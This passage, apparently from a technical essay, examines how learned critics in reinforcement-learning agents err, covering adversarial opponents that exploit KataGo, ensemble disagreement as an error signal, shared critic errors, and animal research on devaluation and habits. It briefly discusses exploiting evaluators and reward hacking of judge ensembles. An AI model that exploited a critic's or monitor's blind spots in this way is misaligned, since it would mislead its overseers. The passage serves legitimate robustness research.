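The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether current versions have the same weakness. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the strongest programs by playing strangely, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim matches the earlier results, but it isn't a test of a particular program.

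### How often such errors occur

High average accuracy leaves room for very large errors in particular situations. The win rates don't measure how common those situations are, because the opponents trained specifically to bring them about. Langosco and colleagues also created their test situation deliberately, by moving the coin. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their work. This suggests that ordinary games rarely expose these errors, although few players would have been looking for them.

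Matches between programs are a poor way to find out how trained agents handle unfamiliar situations. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports on agents for a card game that were closely matched against each other but were 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them. The comparison is tentative because it used only one such training run per agent. In football, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automated search for situations where a strong trained agent does worse than a weaker one. The search found many kinds of these situations, but because it favours failures, its results don't measure how often they would arise by chance.

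Measuring a critic's error rate requires knowing the correct values. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) measured error rates in small games by comparing learned values with exact solutions. For Othello and 9×9 Go, it had to rely on match results, which can show that a value function is useful but not where it is wrong.

A robot might have no opponent trying to mislead it, but its own planner can also find the critic's errors. The planner's search is less targeted than the attacks on KataGo. It favours actions with a low predicted cost, whether or not the prediction is wrong, while KataGo's opponents trained on what won games. The attacks may therefore overstate how often such a robot would go wrong, and tests in randomly chosen situations may understate it.

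## Disagreement among critics as a warning of error

If several critics predict different costs for the same plan, they can't all be right. An agent can check for disagreement before it acts, without knowing the true future cost. Designers therefore often train an *ensemble*, a group of critics that learn the same task separately, and treat a wide spread of predictions as a sign that the critics lack experience with the situation. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the critics may all be wrong in the same way.

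### Uncertainty that experience can remove

A robot can be unsure about a cost for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much the robot learns. At the doorway described earlier, each passage has a 10% chance of an accident that costs 10 and otherwise costs nothing. After 10,000 passages, the robot can estimate the average cost of 1 very accurately, but it still can't predict whether the next passage will cause an accident. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A corridor that the robot has never entered might cost exactly 3 every time, and the robot would learn this cost in one visit.

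Only epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the critic is wrong, since the critic is supposed to predict the average cost. The costs of single passages through the doorway have a standard deviation of 3, but an average over n passages has a typical error of 3/√n, or 1.3 after five passages and 0.03 after 10,000. The spread of an ensemble's predictions should shrink in the same way. A robot that measured the spread of the costs instead would keep treating the doorway as unexplored even after 10,000 passages.

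### Ways to estimate what a critic doesn't know

The usual method is an ensemble, which works as follows:

1. The designers create several critics, often five, with the same architecture but different random starting parameters.
2. All the critics train on the agent's experience. In a *bootstrapped* ensemble, each one gets its own random resample of that experience, in which some steps appear several times and others not at all. (This is the statistician's sense of the word and has nothing to do with training on later predictions.)
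3. For any state, the agent computes the mean and standard deviation of the predictions.

Where data are plentiful, training pulls all the critics towards the same values. Elsewhere, the differences in their starting parameters and resamples remain.

Those leftover differences may overstate or understate the real uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows this for a linear model, in which training never changes the parameters in directions that the data don't cover. If the designers double the scale of the random starting parameters, the disagreement about uncovered states also doubles, even though the data are the same. When training instead fully determines the parameters, the critics become nearly identical and their disagreement falls below the real uncertainty. The paper notes that earlier work addresses this by drawing the starting parameters from a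 *prior*, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive, and anchoring training to those starting values.

*Randomised prior functions* are a similar way to make critics disagree at unfamiliar states. Each critic k predicts f_k(s) + p_k(s), where f_k is a trained network and p_k is a fixed random function. Suppose the cost at a familiar state is 5, and p_k is 2 for one critic and −1 for another. Their trained networks learn to output 3 and 6, so both critics predict 5. At an unfamiliar state, f_k has not been trained to cancel p_k, so the predictions differ. Designers can set the scale of the disagreement by choosing the size of the random functions.

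An *epistemic neural network* replaces the ensemble with one network that has an extra random input, z. Training fits the data for every value of z. To estimate its uncertainty, the agent evaluates the same state with several values of z and measures how much the predictions vary. A small added network can handle z, which takes far less compute than training several large critics.

Substitutes that take less compute than a full ensemble may also be less useful. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) tried several that researchers had developed for supervised learning. These did about as well as other leading methods on simple offline tasks, but they couldn't match an ensemble of separate networks on harder ones.

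### Carrying uncertainty back through time

If the robot knows the cost at A exactly but its route leads to a room it has never entered, its future cost from A is almost as uncertain as the cost of the room. A measure based on how often the robot has visited A would capture none of this uncertainty.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, carry uncertainty back with a recursion like the one for future cost. With discounting, it is

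u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[u(s′, a′)]

Here u is an upper estimate of the variance of the predicted future cost, and E averages over the possible next states s′ and the policy's next actions a′. ν is the *local* uncertainty. It combines the agent's uncertainty about the immediate cost with its uncertainty about where the action leads, and the second part counts more when future costs can be large. The discount appears squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². (O'Donoghue and colleagues write the equation for tasks of fixed length, without γ.)

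If the variance at the unexplored room is 4 and the robot is two well-known steps away, the variance u at the robot's position is 0.9⁴ × 4 ≈ 2.6. The standard deviation falls from 2 at the room to about 1.6 at the robot.

O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that u is never smaller than the true variance given the agent's prior and data. The proof assumes that the agent can't return to a state within the same attempt and that average rewards lie in a known range. With a neural network, designers have to approximate ν, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

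The recursion has to add variances because standard deviations don't add over independent steps. Suppose one action leads to a single uncertain reward with a variance of 1, and another leads through ten independent rewards with a variance of 0.1 each. Both totals have a variance of 1. Adding the ten standard deviations would give 3.2 instead of the correct 1, making the longer route seem over three times as uncertain. An agent that explores in proportion to this figure has to take the longer route ten times as often before the two seem equally uncertain. In a simulation, such an agent took much longer to discover that the short route was better.

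An ensemble of critics can carry uncertainty back to earlier states without a separate equation. If one critic predicts 6 for the room and another predicts 2, each passes its own value back to the states before it, so the critics disagree about those states too. This requires each critic to bootstrap from its own predictions, which many designs do not do.

### Five critics and three plans

Suppose five critics score three plans as follows.

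| Plan | Predicted costs | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 5, 4 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 9, 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

An agent that compares A and B by their means chooses B. If it adds one standard deviation to each mean, it chooses A. The switch from B to A happens once the agent adds more than 0.4 standard deviations, so its choice depends on a coefficient that the designers have to pick.

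Either rule selects Plan C. If its true cost is 12, every critic's prediction is off by 10, and the level of disagreement among the critics does not reveal the error.

Taking the lower of two predicted rewards, as TD3 does, doesn't correct an error that both critics share. *RE-SAC* (2026), which applies ensembles to the control of bus fleets, writes the minimum as the mean minus a deduction for disagreement. For two critics, the deduction is half the difference between them, so predictions of 10 and 12 give 11 − 1 = 10. If a shared error raised both predictions by 5, to 15 and 17, the deduction would still be 1 and the minimum would also be 5 too high.

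### How well disagreement tracks measured error

Spieler and Behnke tested the signal on the simulated dog's running task, using a version of BMPC with five critics. They compared the critics' average disagreement in each episode with the size of the value error and with the return. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when the episodes fall in the same order on both measures, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

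| What controlled the dog | Disagreement and value error | Disagreement and return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.68 | −0.93 |
| MPPI planner | 0.68 | −0.88 |
| Dream-MPC, their gradient planner | 0.46 | −0.80 |

Disagreement was moderately related to the critics' error and more closely to how badly the dog ran. Falls might explain the difference. A fallen dog is in an unfamiliar position, which could make the critics disagree, and it receives little reward whether or not they predicted the fall.

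The correlation is weakest for Dream-MPC. Spieler and Behnke suggest that replanning corrects some errors and that the gradient planner stays closer to the policy's actions. Dream-MPC also penalises disagreement, which may remove many of the cases where the critics disagree most and make any correlation harder to detect.

These figures come from a single task and describe whole episodes. A planner needs a signal that identifies which of several plans from the same state the critics have scored wrongly, which is harder to provide. Disagreement could rank episodes well and still fail to identify those plans.

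Tests of world-model ensembles raise further doubts. These ensembles predict states instead of costs, but designers use their disagreement in the same way. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. When the actions were random, it was 0.03, which the paper calls inconclusive. The correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the later actions moved away from the training data, where an agent would most need a warning. Combining disagreement with a separate measure of similarity to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

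*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested whether the size of the disagreement matched the size of the error in an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements. If the reported standard deviations were right and the errors normal, the outcome would fall within one standard deviation of the mean 68% of the time. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it did so only 15% of the time, because the reported standard deviations were about five times too small. The models in this ensemble were trained independently, and an ensemble whose members shared most of their network was about twice as overconfident.

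Designers can use measured errors to correct the scale of an ensemble's spread. One way is *conformal calibration*, which *UNIQ* (2026) uses in offline reinforcement learning because the size of the spread varies from task to task. In the basic method, designers divide the error in each case with a known outcome by the ensemble's spread for that case. If 90% of the ratios are below 4, they multiply every spread by 4, and the resulting intervals should contain about 90% of new outcomes. This holds if the new cases resemble the old ones, but a planner looks for unusually promising cases, which may not. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* corrected its ensemble with a multiplier for each prediction length, but on a model that had never seen the test episodes, the corrected figures were within the accepted range in only 17 of 36 conditions.

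Disagreement may be a more reliable warning for agents that only compare plans. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. It found that disagreement was better at identifying wrong estimates of the difference between two quantities than wrong estimates of a single quantity. When one estimate was valid and the other invalid, the invalid one had the greater disagreement about 87% of the time for differences and roughly 71% of the time for single quantities. An error that affects both quantities equally cancels out in the difference. A planner comparing two plans would benefit in the same way, but only if the critics' shared error is about the same for both. In the example, the shared error was 10 for Plan C and might be close to zero for Plan A.

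### Planners that avoid disagreement

Dream-MPC subtracts a penalty from a plan's predicted reward at each simulated step and again at the final state. The penalty is

0.01 × mean of the critics' values × their standard deviation

With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the penalty is 5, or one standard deviation. With a mean of 10, it is only a tenth of a standard deviation. Spieler and Behnke included the mean so that one coefficient would suit different tasks, but the formula is still sensitive to scale. Doubling every reward doubles the plan's value and quadruples the penalty. If an agent's costs were expressed as negative rewards, the mean would be negative and the formula, taken literally, would reward disagreement.

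Spieler and Behnke also added the penalty to two finished agents that plan with MPPI.

| Average score | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and other simulated bodies | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 67% | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Humanoid with hands | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

The large losses on the humanoid come from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand. TD-MPC2's score there fell from 5,037 to 399, and BMPC's from 4,125 to 2,279. On the other seven humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2's average fell from 150 to 133, while BMPC's rose from 289 to 370. Scale may be part of the explanation, since scores for reaching are many times larger than for the other tasks and the penalty may have outweighed the reward there. It can't be the whole explanation, because the reaching score hardly changed when Spieler and Behnke removed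 the penalty from Dream-MPC itself. They found the penalty more useful when the agent also trained with the gradient planner.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* sets the penalty differently. Its agent, PL-MPC, extends the version of TD-MPC2 in which the policy learns to follow the planner. When PL-MPC scores the last state of a simulated plan, it subtracts η(u) × u from the predicted value, where u is the standard deviation of the critics' predictions and

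η(u) = 0.5 × σ((u − average recent u) / standard deviation of recent u)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The agent therefore subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation when disagreement is typical and half when it is extreme. If recent disagreement had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, Plan A's cost in the example would rise from 4.4 to 4.5 and Plan B's from 3.4 to 4.7, so the agent would narrowly prefer A. Measuring disagreement against recent levels avoids Dream-MPC's problem with scale.

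Removing this penalty lowered the average score on two difficult humanoid tasks.

| Task | Full method | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing on an unstable board | 387 ± 255 | 206 ± 63 |
| Running over hurdles | 466 ± 200 | 296 ± 21 |

The evidence is thinner than these averages suggest, because each comes from only three training runs. The full method completed the hurdles task in 19% of trials on average, but its best run succeeded in 58% and the other two almost never did. One run also produced most of the successes on the balancing task. The paper didn't measure whether the critics' predictions were accurate, and it describes disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of error. The penalty may therefore have helped in some way other than steering the planner away from wrong predictions.

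### Why critics can be wrong together

Suppose J critics each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies groups of automated judges, shows that the average disagreement, measured as a variance, is then

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If each of J critics has error variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the ensemble's mean has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). With five critics and σ = 1, this variance is 0.2 + 0.8ρ.

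| Correlation between critics' errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the critics' errors become more alike, the disagreement falls while the error of the mean rises. Adding critics wouldn't help much, because the error variance of the mean can't fall below ρσ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores without an outside reference or further assumptions. LeCun's agent can use its intrinsic cost as such a reference, but only for states it simulates correctly or actually reaches.

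Shared data is one cause of shared errors. If the robot's first five passages through the doorway include no accident, every resample of those passages contains only zero costs. Every well-trained critic then predicts a cost of 0, so the ensemble agrees on a prediction that is too low by 1. Similarly, five critics trained on CoinRun levels where the coin is always beside the end wall would probably all learn to value the wall.

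Critics built from different kinds of networks may still make the same errors. In *Wrong Together*, 58% of the variance in the simulators' errors was common to all of them. In tests of KataGo, a transformer trained by self-play evaluated rings of stones wrongly in much the same way as the usual network, so in an ensemble, both might have rated a doomed ring as safe.

Real measurements can correct a shared error even if disagreement can't reveal it. *Wrong Together* estimated each question's bias from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for other countries. This lowered the average error from 0.194 to 0.129, while subtracting a bias taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 0.246. The correction worked because about two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country. Errors shared by critics might vary much more between the states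 they evaluate.

Critics in an ensemble often also share parts of their design. In TD-MPC2, all five critics receive the same embedding from one encoder. If the encoder maps a wet floor and a dry floor to the same embedding, no critic can distinguish them. Training can also make the critics more alike. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) found that disagreement usually started high and fell during training, especially relative to the predicted values, which grew. Some of that fall may reflect real learning, but critics would also converge if they were all approaching the same wrong values.

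Searching over many plans makes disagreement an even less reliable warning. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10. For each plan, five critics have one error in common, and each critic also has an error of its own. All these errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest mean prediction, which is 2.7 too low on average. Shared errors, which cause no disagreement, account for 2.3 of that, because averaging the predictions removes most of the individual errors.

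The critics disagree no more about the chosen plan than about any other. With normal errors of this kind, the spread of the five predictions is independent of their mean, so choosing a plan with a low mean doesn't favour a wide spread. If the planner adds a penalty for disagreement, it favours plans on which the critics agree by chance, and the chosen plan looks safer than a typical one. Disagreement is useful only when the critics are really more uncertain about some plans than others. Even then, a planner that avoids disputed plans still chooses among the rest, where an error that makes a plan look good is more likely to be shared by all the critics.

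### Separate critics with the same training targets

Many methods, including TD3 with its pair of critics, train every critic in an ensemble towards the same cautious target. In 2022 Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that when designers use the spread of the critics' predictions to make estimates pessimistic, this shared target can make the estimates optimistic instead.

Neural networks can produce this effect because states share parameters. Suppose raising the training target computed from state 2 by 1 lowers every critic's prediction for state 1 by 0.5. In terms of cost, let the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 at state 1 from their starting parameters, and 2 at state 2. With a shared target and γ = 0.9, training proceeds as follows:

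1. To be cautious, the agent adds one standard deviation, 2, to the mean predicted cost of state 2.
2. This raises the shared target by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
3. The higher target lowers every prediction for state 1 by 0.9.
4. The agent then adds the standard deviation at state 1, which is only 0.5.

The final estimate for state 1 is 0.4 lower than it would have been without caution. The uncertainty about state 2 hasn't added to the spread at state 1, because all the critics received the same target.

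With independent targets, each critic trains on its own prediction for state 2. If the two sources of variation are independent, the standard deviation at state 1 becomes √(0.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.0. Adding this standard deviation can only raise the estimated cost.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved a general version of this result for infinitely wide networks. They also simulated 1,000 random datasets with linear critics, discarding any in which training would have diverged. The shared target gave an optimistic adjustment in 221 of them, but the datasets were artificial, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens in practice. Their method, MSG, gives each critic a separate network and its own targets, and trains the policy to maximise the mean prediction minus a standard deviation. It did much better than earlier offline methods on tasks in which a four-legged robot had to navigate a maze.

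The claim that independent targets always give pessimistic estimates is true only relative to the ensemble's mean. If all five critics underestimate a cost by about 10 and differ from one another by only 1, adding their disagreement to the mean still leaves the prediction far too low.

Some recent planners still train their critics on shared targets. In PL-MPC, every critic trains towards a target based on the lower of two randomly chosen critics' predictions, and the planner later measures disagreement among those same critics. *Beyond Policy Alignment* doesn't compare this with using independent targets, so it is unclear how much of the critics' uncertainty the planner misses.

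### Caution and exploration

An agent can use disagreement to avoid uncertain plans or to seek them out. Both uses can share one formula:

score = mean predicted cost + k × standard deviation

A positive k makes the agent cautious, and a negative k makes it explore. In the example, k = 1 gives scores of 4.9 for A, 6.4 for B and 2 for C, while k = −1 gives 3.9, 0.4 and 2. The cautious agent chooses C and incurs its unexpected cost of 12. The exploring agent chooses B and learns which critic was closest.

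O'Donoghue and colleagues used uncertainty to guide exploration. Their agent draws a random number for each action, multiplies it by the action's standard deviation and adds the result to the mean predicted reward, so it tries uncertain actions more often than familiar ones that look equally good. DQN usually explores by taking an occasional random action. Replacing that with this method improved performance on 51 of 57 Atari games.

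Theories of planning can also give the same quantity opposite signs. Arnez and Gomez-Villa show that the ensemble variance used by PLDM, a joint-embedding world model, matches a term for information gain in *active inference*, a theory in which agents act partly to reduce their uncertainty. PLDM treats the variance as a cost and so avoids it, whereas an agent following the theory would seek the information.

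A planner can also use disagreement to set how much it relies on its critics, as Schoch and Ryll's does. STEVE, an earlier method that *Beyond Policy Alignment* describes, combines estimates from different lookahead lengths according to the uncertainty of the world model and the critics. If the estimate after one simulated step has a variance of 4 and the estimate after five steps has a variance of 1, inverse-variance weighting gives the longer simulation 80% of the weight. This helps when the world model is more reliable than the critics, but it gives the world model too much weight if the model's uncertainty is underestimated.

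A robot could also halt and ask a person for help when disagreement exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it would ask about Plan B and carry out Plan C. *UNIQ* describes a method by Kidambi and colleagues that uses a similar threshold to mark states on which several world models disagree, then applies a very large penalty to any simulated step that enters them.

False alarms would limit this approach. Suppose 1% of plans contain a serious error, and the threshold catches 80% of those but flags 10% of the sound plans. Out of 1,000 plans, the robot would ask about 107, only eight of which would contain a serious error, and it would miss two other plans that did. People who answer mostly unnecessary questions may stop checking carefully. Raising the threshold would mean fewer questions but more missed errors.

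Caution can prevent a robot from getting the data that would make the caution unnecessary. Suppose a familiar route has a cost of 5, and the critics' predictions for a new route have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the robot adds one standard deviation to the mean (k = 1), the new route scores 6, so the robot never takes it. If the new route's true cost is 3, the robot incurs 2 more than necessary on every trip, and the critics' disagreement about the route never shrinks. An exploring robot would try the new route once and then keep using it, unless the trial wrecked the robot. Designers can let the robot explore in a simulator and make it cautious only in the real world, but what it learns transfers only where the simulator is accurate.

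The conflict would be especially direct if LeCun's agent had the hard-wired drive towards new situations that he suggests. A planner that penalized disagreement among critics would penalize many of the new situations that the drive favours, and could cancel the drive without any change to the intrinsic cost.

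## What animals and people show about learned values and innate signals

LeCun likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotions. The match is loose, because animals also learn new fears there, whereas training never changes the intrinsic cost. Steven Byrnes also bases his account on the brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem* (2022), he separates innate drives from learned models that predict what those drives will signal. One of these models is the value function, his counterpart of the critic.

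He and LeCun disagree about which part ends up controlling behaviour. Experimenters can study a version of this question in animals by changing an outcome's value after an animal has learned to expect it, then checking whether the animal's behaviour follows the old value or the new one.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The standard account of reward learning in the brain closely resembles the training of a critic. On this account, neurons that release dopamine signal a *prediction error*, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the one-step target minus the prediction. If an animal expects two drops of juice, three drops raise the neurons' firing, one drop lowers it and two leave it unchanged. The brain uses the error to correct the prediction.

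Some researchers doubt that this is dopamine's main role. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, an effect they call "wanting", and that it doesn't produce pleasure or reward learning. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) complicates both views. It found that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently when the body lacks it, so past learning alone doesn't determine the signal. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the neurons' main targets, had no effect on the appetite for salt. Tests of behaviour are safer evidence here because they don't depend on settling what dopamine does.

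### A lever for food that has turned bad

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then made one group ill after it ate the food it had worked for, and a control group ill after it ate the free food, so that each group developed an aversion to that food. When the researchers tested the lever without delivering any food, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

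Suppose the food was worth 5 during training and −2 after the illness. An animal that stored a single value for pressing would still have a value near 5, because no press had ever produced food that it disliked. An animal that predicts the food and considers its current worth would value pressing at −2. Leaving out the food during the test matters because the rats could otherwise have learned from each new pellet that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The control group shows that illness alone didn't make rats press less.

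The new value doesn't always affect lever pressing so easily. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats fell ill once after drinking sugar water. Only those that tasted it again before the test pressed the lever less. Robert Rescorla, however, found an effect without a second taste.

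Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. The next day, rats that had become ill immediately afterwards performed the second action less than rats that had become ill six hours later, but they performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action as well.

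This resembles bootstrapping, which also changes the values of later steps before earlier ones, but a critic that only bootstraps would have to repeat the sequence to pass the change back, while the rats only had to taste the sugar water. They evidently connected the first action with the sugar water, but didn't apply the water's new value to that action until they had experienced it.

### Habits in rats, and the search for them in people

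Long training can make rats insensitive to a change in the value of their food. Adams later compared rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses and with 500. After the food became unpleasant, the first group pressed less, while the second pressed as much as before. Psychologists call such behaviour a *habit*. But rats that can choose between actions during training may stay sensitive to the outcome's value however long they train.

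In people, the effect has been hard to reproduce. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people trained for one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments, two of which closely repeated this one. None found that longer training made people act more out of habit.

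The table gives the results of the two repetitions. The changes are in presses per second, from the end of training to the test.

| Group | Average presses in training | Change for the snack still wanted | Change for the unwanted snack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| New York, three days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Amsterdam, one day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
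| Amsterdam, three days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

If longer training had created habits, the gap would have been smaller after three days, but it was about the same in Amsterdam and slightly larger in New York. In each study, a statistical comparison favoured a model without an effect of training length by a factor of about four, which is only moderate evidence. De Wit and colleagues also note that the original participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, where stress may have made habits more likely to show.

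Researchers still disagree about why these experiments failed. All groups kept pressing somewhat for the unwanted outcome. Some researchers think people reach their maximum level of habit after very little training, so more training can't add to it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests instead that the apparent habits come from flaws in the procedure. People may still have wanted the food or misunderstood the aim of the task. That study replaced the food with money and again found no effect of training length. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, and didn't detect habits either.

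Some other methods have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game and found that habits grew with training. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found that after long training, people made habit-like errors when they responded quickly, but few when they took longer. This suggests that people form habits but usually override them if they have time. The method still needs checking against other tests, and the researchers excluded about half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another.

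Even a clear habit wouldn't necessarily show that an outdated critic was controlling the behavior. If a rat presses a lever whenever it sees it, without predicting anything, its habit is closer to LeCun's policy network than to his critic. In an exploratory analysis from the phone study, people who relied more on *model-free* learning, which updates values directly from rewards as many critics do, were less habitual.

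### A disgusting cue that became attractive

In the devaluation experiments with rats, illness taught the animals something new about a food. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the animals' bodily state instead, and with it their innate response to a taste. Their experiment with 12 rats went as follows:

1. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then put salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing.
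2. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.
3. The researchers injected drugs that made the rats' bodies respond as if they lacked sodium, a state these rats had never experienced.
4. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar water.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although they had always found the salt water disgusting. Their attraction to the other two levers didn't increase, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active.

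When the animals tasted the salt water again later that day, they showed signs of pleasure, such as licking their paws. After five days with free access to salt, they partly lost interest in the lever again. A value learned from their most recent tastes of the very salty water would have kept them interested, because those tastes had been pleasant.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats computed the lever's value afresh from two things, a memory that the lever predicts saltiness and the present state of the body. They describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which in simplified form is

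present value = r + log κ + γV(next state)

Here r is the learned value of the cue and κ (kappa) represents the current bodily state. κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned, so log κ is 0. If r is −3 and nothing further follows, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 20. The formula shows how the sign can change but not which cues change. If κ applied to every cue, the lever that signalled nothing would have become attractive too. It didn't, so the rats must have connected one particular lever with saltiness.

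An agent like LeCun's could do the same if its fixed cost took the body's sodium level as an input. Suppose that with normal sodium, tasting salt has a cost of 4 and going without has a cost of 0, while in a deprived body the costs are 1 and 3. A critic that learned only in the normal state and ignores sodium still predicts 4 for tasting salt and 0 for going without. A planner that simulates the taste and applies the same cost function to the new sodium level gets 1 and 3, so it approaches the salt. An agent such as TD-MPC, which has to learn its reward model, would have no experience of salt being pleasant and might well stay away.

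The experiment doesn't show that rats can use this calculation for every kind of choice. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, salt-deprived rats worked for salt only after tasting it while deprived. They think their own rats responded to a distinctive cue, whereas the earlier rats relied on memories of how good the result of an action had been. They acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for their rats to find a metal lever attractive.

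### Fears that experience doesn't correct

The rats couldn't escape the salt by avoiding the lever, because the tube delivered it anyway, but a person who is afraid of spiders can usually stay away from them. If she leaves the room whenever she sees one, she never has the harmless encounter that would show her that her fear is exaggerated. Her fear can persist for the same reason that a critic's pessimistic errors do.

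Repetition alone doesn't seem to make avoidance rigid. In one experiment by de Wit and colleagues, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected one electrode and told the students so. Those who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing for that wrist than those who had practised twice. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) also found that five times as much training had no effect, although all of it took place in a single session.

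In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes another reason why fears can persist, even in people who do encounter spiders. He draws on the writer Scott Alexander's idea of *trapped priors*. A learned model predicts a bodily reaction, such as a racing heart, and the prediction can itself trigger that reaction. The brain then treats the reaction as evidence that the prediction was right.

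A calculation shows how this could stop learning. Let p be the predicted fear, and suppose that a harmless spider would cause no fear by itself. If a share β of the predicted fear becomes real, the person feels βp, so the prediction error is βp − p = −(1 − β)p. Suppose each encounter corrects a tenth of this error.

| Share of predicted fear that becomes real, β | Fear left after 100 encounters |
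|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 | 100% |

With β = 1, the prediction always comes true and never changes. Byrnes says such a fear may survive thousands of encounters, and that correcting it might take carefully designed exposure therapy, in which a patient faces the feared thing under controlled conditions. He presents this as a claim about the brain, not as an experimental result. Successful exposure therapy wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because therapy also ends ordinary avoidance.

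### What carries over to artificial agents

The salt experiment supports LeCun's idea that a fixed evaluation of a predicted outcome can override a learned value. It also fits Byrnes's model of the brain, in which one of several learned evaluators could predict a salty taste, and innate circuits could then respond to that prediction according to the body's need for salt. The result is therefore evidence against the view that one stored value controls everything, but not evidence for LeCun's idea over Byrnes's model.

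Designers could borrow the idea of using several evaluators. Suppose a robot's critic separately predicts a future cost of 3 from joint strain and 2 from a low battery, for a total of 5. If the configurator then quadruples the weight on the battery cost, the critic can immediately compute a new total of 3 + 4 × 2 = 11. A critic that stored only the total would still predict 5. The new total would only be approximate, because the robot would probably behave differently under the new weights, which would change its future costs.

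Byrnes also suggests that some learned evaluators in the brain stop updating in certain situations. In his account of compassion, a model that detects other people learns only when someone is physically present, but still responds when a person thinks about someone. People therefore don't gradually stop caring about absent friends. A critic that always kept learning would lack this protection, though pausing its learning would also preserve any mistakes it had already made.

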